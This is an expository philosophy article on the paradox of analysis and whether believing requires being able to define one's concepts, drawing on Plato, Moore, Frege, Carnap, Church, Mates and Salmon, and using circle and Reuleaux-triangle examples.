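# The paradox of analysis and belief without definitions

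## The paradox, and the argument that believers must be able to define

The paradox of analysis is a philosophical puzzle about definitions. Philosophers ask what knowledge is, or what a person is, and mathematicians ask what a circle is. Anyone who understands the question about circles has the idea of a circle, and so already seems to grasp whatever a correct answer contains. A correct answer should therefore teach them nothing. Yet people do learn from such answers, and sometimes work for years to find them.

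The puzzle also raises the question of whether people must be able to define the ideas in their beliefs. A small child can apparently believe that a plate is a circle, though few small children can say what a circle is. If having an idea required having its definition ready, most small children could not believe this.

### Basic terms

A *proposition* is what someone believes or asserts, and it is true or false. An English speaker who says "the plate is a circle" and a German speaker who says "der Teller ist ein Kreis" assert the same proposition in different sentences. To believe a proposition is to take it to be true, whether or not one ever says so. *Concepts* are the constituents of thoughts. The thought that the plate is a circle has the concept CIRCLE as a constituent, and so does the thought that no circle has corners. (Capital letters mark concepts. Strictly it is the plate's rim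 that is a circle, and only roughly, but this makes no difference to the puzzle.)

An *analysis* is a statement of what a concept is, in terms of other concepts. A familiar one from geometry is:

> A circle is the set of points in a plane at a fixed distance from one point.

The concept under analysis, here CIRCLE, is the *analysandum*. The complex of concepts it is broken down into, SET OF POINTS IN A PLANE AT A FIXED DISTANCE FROM ONE POINT, is the *analysans*. The paradox concerns this kind of analysis, but philosophers have used the word for other procedures too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analysis*, the ancient Greek geometers used it to mean working back from a result to the principles that prove it.

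### How the paradox arises

Suppose first that the analysandum and the analysans are the same concept. A proposition depends on which concepts occur in it and how they fit together. If CIRCLE and its analysans are one concept, then replacing one with the other should not change the proposition. This replacement turns the geometer's definition into "a circle is a circle", which is trivial in the sense used by Ackerman (1992) in *Analysis and Its Paradoxes*: understanding it entails believing it. The definition is the same proposition, so it must be trivial too.

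Now suppose that the two concepts differ. Then the analysis identifies CIRCLE with something that it is not, and the analysis is false. The two concepts might still apply to exactly the same figures, but that is a weaker claim than the one the analysis makes. With A for the analysandum and C for the analysans, the steps are these:

1. "A is C" is a correct analysis only if A and C are the same concept.
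2. If A and C are the same concept, "A is C" is the same proposition as "A is A".
3. "A is A" is trivial.
4. So "A is C" is either incorrect or trivial.

This is hard to accept, because some analyses look both correct and informative. Ackerman's example is the proposal that knowledge is justified true belief not essentially grounded in any falsehood. Philosophers arrived at it only recently, and many people who understand it doubt it, though nobody doubts that knowledge is knowledge. The same difficulty faces every question of the form "What is X?" Balaguer and Horgan, in *A Solution to the Paradox of Analysis*, mention free will and personhood, and ask how any answer could be both true and informative.

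Ackerman describes a second paradox that is harder than the first to explain psychologically, by saying that the two sentences express one proposition and people are merely slow to see it. It is true that one analyses the concept BROTHER by saying that a brother is a male sibling. Replacing the analysans, "male sibling", with the analysandum, "brother", gives the claim that one analyses the concept BROTHER by saying that a brother is a brother. That claim is false, since repeating a word doesn't analyse anything. People's slowness cannot explain why the replacement turns a truth into a falsehood.

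### From the *Meno* to Moore

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, probably written about 385 BCE (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Plato*), Socrates asks a visitor, Meno, what virtue is, and rejects one answer after another. Meno protests that he has made many speeches about virtue, and thought them very good, but now "cannot say one word as to what it is" (Lamb's translation, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1924). He then asks how Socrates can search for a thing without knowing at all what it is. Socrates restates the challenge as a dilemma. Nobody can inquire into what they know, because they have no need to, or into what they do not know, because they do not know what to look for.

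The paradox of analysis has the same structure as Meno's paradox, in which either there is nothing to find out or the search must fail. Socrates replies to Meno that the soul is immortal and has already learned everything, so what people call learning is only recollection. Even without the immortal soul, his reply suggests that a person may have knowledge they cannot yet put into words.

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore encountered the puzzle while arguing that the concept of good has no analysis. The argument, now called the open question argument, appears in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Suppose someone proposes that to be good is to be what we desire to desire. Moore points out that we can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire a thing. If the proposal were right, this would be the question whether we desire to desire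 to desire to desire the thing, but it is a different question. We understand perfectly well what it would be to doubt that being good and being what we desire to desire go together, so Moore concludes that we have two different notions in mind. Moore holds that every other definition of "good" fails the same test, so the notion must be simple and indefinable.

Moore's test rules out even correct definitions. A pupil who has just learned the geometric definition of a circle can sensibly wonder whether every set of points in a plane at a fixed distance from one point really is a circle. By Moore's reasoning, the pupil then has two notions in mind, so the textbook's definition is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptions of Analysis in Analytic Philosophy* makes clear that the argument about "good" is the paradox of analysis applied to a single case. Without a solution to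 the paradox, it remains uncertain whether "good" has a definition.

The same encyclopedia credits the name to C. H. Langford, an American logician who wrote about Moore's method in *The Philosophy of G. E. Moore*, edited by Schilpp (1942). Langford wrote of the "so-called paradox of analysis", so the phrase may already have been in use. He stated the paradox in terms of verbal expressions. If the expression for the analysandum has the same meaning as the one for the analysans, the analysis states a bare identity and is trivial, and if the meanings differ, the analysis is incorrect.

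Moore answered in the same volume, and began by rejecting the talk of words. Someone might point to two expressions in a language Moore did not know and tell him that they had the same meaning. Moore would understand this remark completely, and would have learned nothing about any concept. What one analyses, he held, is always a concept or a proposition. He then laid down three conditions on a correct analysis:

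- nobody can know that the analysandum applies to an object without knowing that the analysans applies to it;
- nobody can verify that the analysandum applies without verifying that the analysans applies;
- any expression for the analysandum must be synonymous with any expression for the analysans.

Moore's conditions for an analysis are strict. Every cube must have twelve edges, but Langford had observed that people recognise dice and sugar lumps as cubes without knowing how many edges they have. Moore agreed, and concluded that CUBE WITH TWELVE EDGES is not an analysis of CUBE, even though whatever falls under one concept must fall under the other.

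This strictness makes the paradox worse, because a closer tie between analysandum and analysans makes it harder to see what anyone could learn from an analysis. Moore saw that "to be a brother is to be a male sibling" is a different statement from "to be a brother is to be a brother", and suspected that both are partly about the expressions in them. He could not say in what way, and wrote, "I cannot give any clear solution to the puzzle." Others have looked for a solution in the German logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between the sense of an expression and its reference.

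### The definition argument

Apply the first of Moore's conditions to the plate. If the geometer's definition is a correct analysis, then anyone who knows that the plate is a circle also knows that its rim is a set of points at a fixed distance from one point. From there it is a short way to the view that every believer has a definition to offer. The definition argument gets there in three premises:

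1. Believing a proposition requires grasping every concept in it.
2. A correct analysis is a statement of what a concept is.
3. Whoever grasps a concept can state what it is.

Conclusion: whoever believes that the plate is a circle can define a circle.

Each premise has some support. In favour of the first, a person who has no idea what a cardioid is can hear a teacher say that the curve on the board is a cardioid, and can repeat the sentence, but does not seem to believe what the teacher believes about the curve just by doing so. Philosophers often explain grasping a concept in terms of whole propositions. Bealer (1998), in *Concept Possession*, proposes that a person possesses a concept "determinately" if and only if the person determinately understands some proposition that has the concept as part of its content. Bealer takes determinate understanding to be one way of understanding among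 several, which leaves room for lesser ways.

Premise 2 only repeats what an analysis is. Premise 3 is a bolder claim, and an old one. In another of Plato's dialogues, Socrates proposes to the general Laches that whatever people know, they can also say what it is, and Laches agrees. Asked what courage is, Laches replies that a man is courageous if he stays at his post and faces the enemy. This leaves out cavalry who fight while retreating and people who are brave in illness or at sea. His second definition, endurance of the soul, includes foolish endurance. Laches was an experienced soldier who could presumably recognize a brave man, but he could not define courage, even though he had accepted premise 3.

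The argument looks valid. If someone believes that the plate is a circle, then by premise 1 they grasp CIRCLE, and by premise 3 they can state what CIRCLE is. By premise 2, a correct analysis provides that statement, so they can give the analysis, that is, define a circle.

The argument is valid only if its key words keep the same meaning throughout. "Grasp" must mean the same thing in premise 1, where very little may be enough for grasp, as in premise 3, where grasp requires a definition. "State what it is" in premise 3 must mean a full statement, because a person who says that a circle is a shape has stated something about what a circle is without defining it. But if the analysandum and the analysans are one concept, and the substitution in the paradox is legitimate, then even someone who says "a circle is a circle" has asserted the same proposition as the geometer. On that reading everybody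 can define everything, and the conclusion is true but trivial. To be substantive, the conclusion must concern an *articulated definition*, one that the thinker can spell out in terms of other concepts.

Premise 3 also supports the paradox. If everyone who grasps CIRCLE could already spell out what it is, they could learn nothing new from an analysis of it, and correct analyses would be trivial, which is the paradox's conclusion. If premise 3 is false, a person might grasp a concept and still learn something when someone else spells it out. Balcerak Jackson (2012) poses the problem in much this way, asking how a statement can add to our knowledge when it is meant only to make explicit what our grasp of a concept consists in.

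Verdejo (2018) makes a related argument in *Fully Understanding Concept Possession*. If a concept's identity is wholly a matter of what it takes to possess it, Verdejo argues, then nobody can possess a concept without fully understanding it. That conclusion differs from the one about the plate, because full understanding need not include the ability to put it into words. Someone could therefore accept Verdejo's argument and reject premise 3.

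### The child and the pupil

A child who sorts shapes well puts plates, coins and jar lids in one pile and keeps out squares, ovals and hexagons. When asked what a circle is, the child can only say "round", which is not a definition, because eggs and balls are also round. But it seems clear that the child believes that the plate is a circle. This belief explains why the child puts the plate in that pile and why, after hearing that circles have no corners, the child does not look for any on the plate.

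Langford described a similar child in Schilpp's volume, one who learns from examples which things are square. Every square the child recognises has four sides, but the child may be unable to recognise that fact. Doing so takes a grasp of the number four, which means seeing what the sides of a square have in common with the legs of a dog and the wheels of a car. Langford concluded that a fact can be causally effective in recognition even if nobody recognises the fact. The child in his example may lack a concept, not just the word for it. Similarly, a child who sorts circles may not yet have the concepts SET and PLANE, and then could not think the geometer's definition, let alone say it.

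The second case is a pupil some years older, who does offer a definition of a circle as a figure that is equally wide in every direction. All circles have this property, and the pupil uses the definition with confidence and never sorts a classroom shape wrongly. But the definition is mistaken, because other figures have the property too.

The simplest of them is the Reuleaux triangle, named after the nineteenth-century German engineer Franz Reuleaux. You can draw one with a compass, starting from an equilateral triangle with sides of length *s*. An arc of radius *s* centred on each corner joins the other two corners, and the three arcs enclose a figure like a triangle with bulging sides.

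A figure's width in a given direction is the distance between two parallel lines that close on it from either side, like the jaws of a caliper. However a Reuleaux triangle is turned, one jaw rests on a corner and the other touches the opposite arc. Every point of that arc is at distance *s* from the corner, and the line from the corner to the point of contact meets both jaws at right angles. The jaws are therefore always *s* apart, so the figure satisfies the pupil's definition exactly.

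The shape is not a circle. It has three corners, each with an angle of 120 degrees, and no point is equally far from all of its outline. The corners are about 0.58*s* from the middle, and the midpoints of the arcs are about 0.42*s* from it. Measuring the perimeter would not distinguish the shape from a circle of width *s*, because both perimeters are π*s*, but its area is smaller, about 0.70*s*² against 0.79*s*². Engineers have to avoid the pupil's mistake, since a pipe can have the same diameter in every direction without being circular in section.

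The pupil has never had a chance to notice any of this. The shapes in the classroom are circles, squares, ovals, hexagons and ordinary triangles, and only the circles have constant width, so the wrong definition and the right one pick out the same shapes. It would be strange to deny that the pupil believes that the plate is a circle just because the pupil's definition is wrong. But if the definition argument is sound, neither the pupil nor the child believes it.

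Moore (1925), in *A Defence of Common Sense*, had already given a general reason to resist such a result. Everyone understands the sentence "The earth has existed for many years past", and Moore claimed to know for certain that it is true, but he thought nobody knew its correct analysis. He wrote that understanding a meaning is entirely different from being able to analyse it. Understanding has to come first, because people cannot even ask how to analyse what they understand by a sentence unless they already understand it.

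This is in tension with the condition Moore laid down seventeen years later. If nobody can know that a concept applies without knowing that its analysans applies, then people who know that the earth is old must also know that the unknown analysans applies to it. The two positions are compatible only if a person can know this without being able to state it.

A defender of the definition argument can still reply that the child believes only that the plate is ROUND, and the pupil only that it is EQUALLY WIDE IN EVERY DIRECTION. Then neither has ever had a belief about circles as such. The problem with this reply appears when the teacher shows the pupil a Reuleaux triangle, which is equally wide in every direction but is not a circle. We would naturally say that the pupil was wrong about what a circle is and now knows better. On the defender's account, the pupil had never thought about circles,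 and so had no mistaken belief about them for the teacher to correct.

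## Whether a concept and its analysis are the same

According to Premise 2 of the definition argument, a correct analysis states what a concept is. On the strictest reading, the concept and its analysis are identical, so the child's belief that the plate is a circle is also the belief that its edge is a set of points equally far from a centre. On looser readings, the child can have the first belief without the second, but then something else must explain why the geometer's statement is an analysis of CIRCLE and not just a truth about circles. The choice between these readings depends on what propositions are, and philosophers have given several answers to that question.

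### Two definitions of the circle

The equal-distance definition has a rival:

> A circle is the closed plane curve that encloses the most area for its length.

A one-metre loop of string encloses 625 square centimetres when laid out as a square, about 714 as a Reuleaux triangle and about 796 as a circle, which encloses more than any other shape.

The nineteenth-century Swiss geometer Jakob Steiner found a simple argument that a curve fitting this definition also fits the other. Suppose a curve encloses the most area for its length, and two points A and B on it cut its length in half. The line AB must cut the area in half too. Otherwise you could replace the smaller part with a mirror image of the larger part and gain area without adding length.

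Now take any other point P on one of the halves. That half consists of the triangle APB and two outer pieces, which lie along AP and PB. Treat the outer pieces as rigid and hinge them at P. Opening or closing the hinge changes only the area of the triangle, which is greatest when the angle at P is a right angle. The angle must therefore be a right angle already, or else you could adjust the hinge, mirror the result and gain area. Since this goes for every P, the whole curve lies on the circle with diameter AB, and all its points are equally far from the midpoint of AB. (Steiner took for granted that a best curve exists, which later mathematicians had to prove.)

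A person can understand both definitions without knowing that they pick out the same curves. Yet each seems to define a circle correctly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, most complex concepts have more than one analysis of this kind. Its example is the square, which can be analysed as a four-sided regular figure or as a four-sided closed plane figure with equal sides and neighbouring sides at right angles.

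The two definitions of a circle are awkward for the strict reading, on which a concept is identical with its analysis. If CIRCLE is identical with both the complex of concepts in the equal-distance definition and the complex in the most-area definition, then the two complexes are identical with each other. But only the second contains the concept AREA. So either at most one of the definitions is an analysis, or a concept need not be identical with its analysis.

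### Propositions as sets of possible worlds

One theory identifies a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true, where a possible world is a complete way that things might have been. The plate's edge is a circle in exactly the worlds where its points are equally far from a centre, and these are also the worlds where it encloses the most area for its length. On this theory, all three claims are the same proposition, so the child who believes that the plate is a circle also believes the other two. The child also believes that the plate is a circle and there is no largest prime number, because adding a necessary truth does not remove any worlds from the set.

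The theory handles some informative identities well. Astronomers had to discover that the morning star is the evening star. In some possible worlds different bodies appear at dawn and at dusk, so this discovery is a different proposition from the trivial one that the morning star is the morning star. But Materna (1992), in *The paradox of analysis*, shows that the theory does not work as well for mathematics. Someone may know that equilateral triangles are equilateral triangles without knowing that they are the same as equiangular triangles. Both statements are true in every possible world, as are all other mathematical truths, so the theory treats them all as one proposition and implies that anyone who knows that 2 = 2 knows all of mathematics.

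On this view, a believer does not need to choose between definitions of the circle because they have all of them at once. The conclusion of the definition argument is then true only in the trivial sense that everybody can define everything. Steiner's readers would have learned nothing from his argument, which is hard to accept.

### Frege's senses and Husserl's complaint

Frege's distinction between sense and reference separates what the possible-worlds theory treats as the same. The reference of "the morning star" is the planet Venus, and its sense is the way the phrase presents Venus. "The evening star" has the same reference but a different sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this distinction to the paradox. On this view, an analysis is correct if the two expressions have the same reference, and informative if the analysans has a different or more richly articulated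 sense.

For Frege, people believe thoughts, which are composed of senses. Concepts, understood as constituents of thoughts, are therefore senses, although Frege himself used the word "concept" for a kind of referent. The child can think of circles through one sense without having any thought that contains either of the others, so the child needs neither definition to have the belief.

How finely this divides senses depends on when two senses count as the same. Rattan and Durand (2022), in *Mates and the hierarchy*, formulate a test from the Fregean tradition. Two thoughts are identical if and only if nobody who is rational and fully understands them can take conflicting attitudes to them. A careful student may accept that all points on the plate's edge are equally far from a centre but suspend judgement about whether the edge encloses the most area for its length. The student seems rational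 and seems to understand both thoughts fully, so the two definitions have different senses, and at most one of them can have the same sense as "circle".

Rattan and Durand observe that, if the test is applied strictly, even BROTHER and MALE SIBLING may count as different concepts, in which case no ordinary analysis preserves sense. The test allows an exception, since a person who doubts that a brother is a male sibling may only partially understand one of the concepts. But a defender of the strict reading who uses this exception must say that the pupil who wonders about the geometer's definition does not fully understand CIRCLE.

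Edmund Husserl, who later founded phenomenology, criticized Frege's definitions in *Philosophy of Arithmetic* (1891), before Frege had published the distinction. Frege had defined numbers by one-to-one pairing. Roughly, the number of moons of Mars is the class of all concepts whose instances can be paired off with the moons of Mars, with none left over. Husserl objected that such a definition captures only the concept's extension, the things it applies to, and misses its content. A person who thinks that Mars has two moons does not seem to be thinking about a class of concepts.

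Frege replied in his 1894 *Review of Dr. E. Husserl's Philosophy of Arithmetic* that if the objection were good, it would count against every definition in mathematics. A mathematician may define a conic section as the curve in which a plane cuts a cone, or as a plane curve with an equation of the second degree. The two phrases differ in sense but pick out the same curves, and mathematicians choose between them for convenience. Frege added that anyone who wants a definition to reproduce an idea in the mind faces a dilemma. If the definition expresses the same idea, it is pointless, and if it expresses a different one, it is wrong. This dilemma is the paradox of analysis, which Frege stated nearly half a century before Langford's essay on Moore.

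Hill (1994), in *Frege's Attack on Husserl and Cantor*, calls the review "damaging, abusive" and thinks that philosophers have trusted it too readily. Frege's reply does not refute Husserl's observation. It shows that a mathematician may define the circle in either way, because mathematics needs only the right reference. But it does not settle what people have in mind when they think about circles, which is what the definition argument needs. Premise 1 concerns what a believer grasps, which for Frege is a sense. If premise 2 guarantees only the right reference, the analysis need not spell out anything that the believer grasps.

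### Propositions with structure

Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher who had learned logic from Frege, tried to keep both kinds of sameness. In *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), he assigned every expression an intension, roughly what it applies to in each possible case. "Circle" and its two definitions have the same intension. For belief reports, he required a closer match, called *intensional isomorphism*. Two sentences are intensionally isomorphic if they have the same construction and their corresponding parts have the same intension.

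"The plate's edge is a circle" has a single word where the geometer's sentence has a long phrase, so the two are not isomorphic, and someone can believe what the first expresses without believing what the second does. Rattan and Durand explain that the analysis is correct because the intensions are the same and informative because the structures differ, which answers the paradox. A believer needs neither definition, as on Frege's view.

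The American logician Alonzo Church found the test too lax for single words. In *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief* (1954), he imagines a language with one word, P, for numbers less than 3, and another, Q, for any number *n* such that *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* for some positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z*. Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians proved in the 1990s, implies that P and Q have the same intension. By Carnap's test, a person who doubts the theorem and believes that some number is Q but not P would therefore believe that some number is P but not P. A similar problem arises for the circle if "radial" is a new word for curves that fit the equal-distance definition and "maximal" a new word for those that fit the most-area definition. By Carnap's test, believing that the plate is a radial would be the same as believing that it is a maximal, though Carnap meant to keep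 the two definitions apart.

Church made two changes. He required corresponding words to be synonyms, rather than just have the same intension, but he also let a single word take the place of a longer phrase if the two are synonymous, for example because someone introduced the word as an abbreviation for the phrase. Under the second change, if "circle" is short for the equal-distance phrase, then the child who believes that the plate is a circle also believes the geometer's proposition, but does not thereby believe the most-area one. Church's view, unlike Frege's or Carnap's, can therefore single out one definition as part of what every believer believes, though it does not follow that the believer can state it.

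Materna puts the structure in the propositions themselves rather than in sentences. The expressions "6 : 2" and "√9" both lead to the number 3, one by division and the other by taking a square root. Materna calls such procedures *constructions*, following the Czech logician Pavel Tichý, and takes them to be what expressions mean and what people know or believe. They are not linguistic, since different notations can express the same one. On this view, the two definitions of the circle are two constructions of one property, and a person may use either without the other. This explains why Steiner's argument is informative, but it does not settle which construction, if any, the child uses. CIRCLE might be one of the two, or it might reach the property directly, without any of the geometer's steps.

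### One proposition in different guises

The American philosopher Nathan Salmon explains doubt without dividing propositions so finely. In *Illogical Belief*, Salmon (1989) treats belief as involving a person, a proposition and a *guise*, a way the person takes the proposition. To believe a proposition is to agree to it under at least one guise. To withhold belief is to be familiar with it under some guise but not agree to it under that guise. A person can therefore believe a proposition and withhold belief from it at the same time.

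Salmon's example is Lois Lane, who knows Superman both as a hero and as the reporter Clark Kent. Salmon holds that she believes that Clark Kent is Superman, because she agrees to this proposition when it is put as "Superman is Superman", even though she laughs at it when it is put as "Clark Kent is Superman". We normally say that she does not realise that Clark Kent is Superman, but Salmon thinks this is literally false. People use belief reports to convey the guise, or how the proposition is presented to the believer, as well as the proposition itself, so they mistake a fact about the guise for a failure to believe.

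Names may be a special case, but Salmon (1990), in *A Millian Heir Rejects the Wages of Sinn*, tells a similar story about ordinary synonyms. Sasha, who is learning English, reads "catsup" on bottles at breakfast and "ketchup" on bottles at lunch, and concludes that they are two condiments. The words mean the same, and Sasha has learned each from the labels and the sauce, much as other people learn one of them. "Catsup is ketchup" expresses the trivial proposition that ketchup is ketchup, but it is news to Sasha, who learns that the two words apply to the same thing.

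Suppose "circle" and the equal-distance phrase express the same concept. The child then believes the geometer's proposition under the guise that goes with "the plate is a circle". A pupil who has just heard the definition and is still wondering about it also believes the proposition under that guise, but withholds belief under the guise that goes with the definition. The child has never met the proposition in the geometer's form, so neither believes it nor withholds belief under that second guise. Believing the proposition therefore requires some guise, but not an articulated definition.

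Salmon's theory allows this result but does not establish it. *Illogical Belief* holds that a simple word normally contributes a single unit to a proposition, while a compound phrase contributes a complex of what its parts contribute. By that rule, "circle" and the phrase that defines it would usually contribute different things. Salmon claims only that philosophers' analyses of knowing or perceiving may be necessary truths that one can know without observation, and he denies that they state synonyms. Guises show how somebody could doubt an analysis if it were identical with the concept, but whether it is identical remains open.

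### Mates's argument about synonyms

In 1950 the American philosopher Benson Mates made trouble for any view on which synonyms are interchangeable in belief reports. Take "Greek" and "Hellene", a pair that Hilary Putnam later used to illustrate the argument, and assume that they are perfect synonyms. Compare two statements:

1. Nobody doubts that whoever thinks Homer was a Greek thinks Homer was a Greek.
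2. Nobody doubts that whoever thinks Homer was a Greek thinks Homer was a Hellene.

The first statement seems true. The second is false if even one person has the doubt, and some philosophers do. But the two statements differ only in that one synonym replaces another, so the replacement has turned a truth into a falsehood. Mates used this argument against Carnap's account of synonymy as isomorphism and noted that it works equally well against any other account. Putnam observed that, taken at face value, the argument would show that no two different terms are synonyms.

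The same goes for an analysis. Even if "circle" and the equal-distance phrase mean exactly the same, many people will doubt that every child who thinks the plate is a circle thinks that its points are equally far from a centre. If Mates is right, exchanging analysandum and analysans is not safe in every sentence, even when they are synonymous. The trivial "A is A" in the paradox comes from such an exchange.

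Church replied that nobody really has the doubt. He assumed that "fortnight" means a period of fourteen days and argued from a translation into German, which has no separate word for a fortnight. He concluded that a person cannot doubt that whoever believes something lasted less than a fortnight believes it lasted less than a period of fourteen days. According to Church, Mates, "whatever he himself may tell us", doubted a claim about English, namely that whoever fits the description containing "fortnight" also fits the one containing the longer phrase.

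Tyler Burge attacked this reply in his 1978 paper *Belief and Synonymy*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications of the Logistic Method* sets out one of the objections using the words "lawyer" and "attorney". It is a truism that "is an attorney" fits a person if and only if that person is an attorney, and a similar truism holds for "is a lawyer". Someone who accepts both truisms cannot confine the doubt to the words, because doubting that "is an attorney" fits every lawyer quickly leads to doubting that every lawyer is an attorney, which is the doubt Church declared impossible.

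The encyclopedia answers that a person must know what "attorney" means to use the truism. This works for a beginner in English, but it does not obviously help Church, who stipulated that the doubters know English well enough to have no doubt about what "fortnight" means. Burge's objection still has force for philosophers who doubt that synonyms are interchangeable, because they know both words perfectly well. The encyclopedia also concedes that Church never explained how such people could have the doubt about English.

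Burge also objected to the argument from German. He wrote that a good translation should preserve truth, so one must settle whether Mates's report is true before deciding how to translate it. Salmon (1993), in *A Problem in the Frege-Church Theory of Sense and Denotation*, answers that translators regularly translate sentences without knowing whether they are true, because they only need to know what the words mean. This seems right for ordinary translation, but it assumes that the meaning of a belief report depends only on the meanings of its words, which is close to what Mates had questioned.

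Church's own treatment of the paradox of analysis creates a more serious difficulty for him. In a 1946 review, he seems to have explained the informativeness of an analysis by distinguishing between two phrases that name one proposition. For example, a phrase naming the proposition that Sherlock Holmes has an older brother may contain the word "brother" or the words "male sibling". The two phrases denote the same proposition but have different senses. Salmon points out that, on Frege's theory, the same difference in sense must appear when sentences with "brother" and "male sibling" occur in a belief report. But Church's answer to Mates requires that there be no difference. Salmon gives up Church's solution to the paradox and appeals to guises.

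Rattan and Durand choose the other solution. Frege held that words in a belief report refer to their ordinary senses, so they need further senses there, and others again in a report within a report. "Greek" and "Hellene" could have the same ordinary sense but differ in these further senses, which would make the first of Mates's statements true and the second false. The second can be false without anybody being confused about Greeks, because it is enough that a speaker who fully understands both words wrongly supposes that somebody else has the doubt. Rattan and Durand think that the paradox of analysis, by contrast, must involve incomplete understanding. If the two concepts are the same, a person who doubts the analysis has not fully understood it.

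### What makes an analysis an analysis of the concept

Theories that separate CIRCLE from its definitions avoid the problem of triviality. On these theories, the geometer's definition is a different proposition from "a circle is a circle", so someone who already believes that a circle is a circle can still learn the definition. But they face the other horn of the paradox, because the analysis seems to be about a different concept.

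A natural suggestion is that the two concepts present the same property. Bealer's *Toward a New Theory of Content* makes a proposal of this kind for "chew" and "masticate". On this proposal, our practices of using the two words present one property differently, so sentences containing them can express different propositions. A child can have a belief about chewing without having the concept of a linguistic practice, so the belief is not about words. But analysis requires more than sameness of property. Sameness is symmetric, whereas BROTHER does not analyse MALE SIBLING even though MALE SIBLING analyses BROTHER. An analysis also breaks a concept down into parts, which "masticate" does not do for "chew".

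In *Analysis and Analyticity*, Schick tries to supply the missing direction. One concept *explicitly* contains another if nobody can apprehend the first without apprehending the second, as MALE SIBLING contains MALE. It *implicitly* contains another if someone can apprehend the first without the second, but anyone who has the first would, on coming to apprehend the second, accept that it applies to everything the first does. BROTHER implicitly contains MALE. An analysis must be logically equivalent to the original concept and implicitly contained in it. It must also have more explicit parts, none of them equivalent to the original by itself.

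Schick compares a concept to a mosaic, which a person can see without seeing each piece. Someone who turns their attention to the pieces sees a different pattern, though the pieces are the same. So the analysis has the same composition as the concept but a different structure. The child who sees only the pattern does not need to apprehend the pieces. "A brother is a brother" is not an analysis, because the structure has not changed.

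On this account, the most-area definition is a theorem about circles, not an analysis of CIRCLE. Someone who has the concept and comes to understand the definition may well refuse to accept it until they see a proof, so the concept does not implicitly contain it. The equal-distance definition is a better candidate, since most people accept it once they have drawn a circle with a pin and string.

This may not be enough, however. Schick requires that *everyone* who has the concept would accept the definition on apprehending it, and the pupil who believes that circles are the figures of constant width might hesitate. The requirement causes more trouble in philosophy. Many people understand the definition of knowledge that Ackerman used as an example but do not accept it. On Schick's account, either they lack the concept of knowledge or the definition is not an analysis. If the account rules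 out every disputed analysis, it explains only how analyses can be mildly surprising.

### Explication

Another answer, Carnap's, was to stop requiring that a concept and its analysis be the same. An *explication* replaces a vague concept, from everyday life or an earlier stage of science, with a new, more exact one. Carnap's examples, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, include Frege's and Bertrand Russell's definitions of the number two, and the replacement of the everyday concept of warmth with that of temperature. An explication can be informative because it introduces something new. It is not incorrect merely because the new concept differs from the old one, since it is meant to differ.

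Beaney takes a more moderate position in *Sinn, Bedeutung and the Paradox of Analysis*, on which analysis extends or refines our ordinary conceptions for particular purposes rather than replacing them. Ordinary understanding constrains the analysis, but the analysis need not reproduce it. A good analysis, as part of a wider theory, convinces us that our ordinary talk was imprecise and needed refining.

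The rim of a real plate has small bumps, so no point is exactly equally far from all of it. The child's belief is therefore false by the geometer's definition, as is every similar belief about a coin or a jar lid. If the child's concept tolerates small irregularities, as the everyday one seems to, the belief is true, and the geometer has refined the concept by removing the tolerance. The constraint still rules out some refinements of CIRCLE, such as one that includes the Reuleaux triangle, because people who see its corners deny that it is a circle.

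Refining a concept can also require a choice between definitions that ordinary thought, such as the child's sorting of plates and coins, never had to make. Suppose we measure distance by travelling only north–south or east–west, as on a grid of streets. The points at a fixed distance from a crossroads then form a square standing on one corner, but the curve that encloses the most area for its length, measured in the same way, is a square with its sides parallel to the streets. The two definitions of the circle now pick out different shapes, and mathematicians usually keep the word "circle" for the equal-distance one.

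On this view, premise 2 is true only in the weak sense that an analysis specifies what a concept should become for some purpose, within limits set by how people already use it. Nobody can be expected to state a refinement that no one has yet made. People had beliefs about round shields and cartwheels long before any geometer defined the circle.

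## Grasping a concept without being able to state its definition

The people who made round shields and cartwheels before there were geometers could not have defined a circle. If they still grasped the concept CIRCLE, they are counterexamples to premise 3 of the definition argument, that anyone who grasps a concept can state what it is. A defender of the premise has to deny that they grasped the concept. Socrates often seems to say something similar about people who talk about virtue.

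### Socrates and the charge of fallacy

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro is about to prosecute his own father for murder and defends this as the pious thing to do. Cohen explains in *Socrates on the Definition of Piety* that the search for a definition begins because Socrates wonders whether Euthyphro knows enough about piety to be sure that he is not acting impiously. In *Hippias Major*, Socrates tells a similar story about himself. He was praising parts of some speeches as beautiful and criticising others as ugly when somebody asked how he knew which things were beautiful and whether he could say what the beautiful is, and he found that he could not.

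The British philosopher Peter Geach argued in 1966 that Socrates was making a mistake, which has since gone by the name of the Socratic fallacy. Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, quotes the two assumptions that Geach found in the dialogues:

- anyone who knows that they are applying a term correctly must be able to give a general criterion for applying it;
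- it is no use trying to arrive at the meaning of a term by giving examples.

Geach pointed out that people who agree on examples can look for a criterion that fits them, and people who agree on a criterion can use it to judge examples. People who agree on neither cannot tell whether they mean the same thing by the word, so their discussion is futile. Geach also thought the demand for a criterion was wrong: "We know heaps of things without being able to define the terms" in which we express them.

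Several scholars reply that Socrates never made such a strong demand. He does use examples, as when he grants Laches that soldiers who stay at their posts are courageous. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith think that Socrates requires a definition only from someone who wants to judge in general, as an expert does, and that other people may still know a few clear cases. Green, in *The “Socratic Fallacy” and the Priority of Controversy*, attributes to Socrates a rule of method for controversial cases, and Euthyphro's lawsuit is one of those. Wolfsdorf objects that the story in *Hippias Major* does not fit these weaker readings. The speeches in it were ordinary, yet Socrates went away angry with himself and determined to find a teacher. He would have had no reason to be angry if he thought he knew which speeches were beautiful and lacked only an expert's general knowledge.

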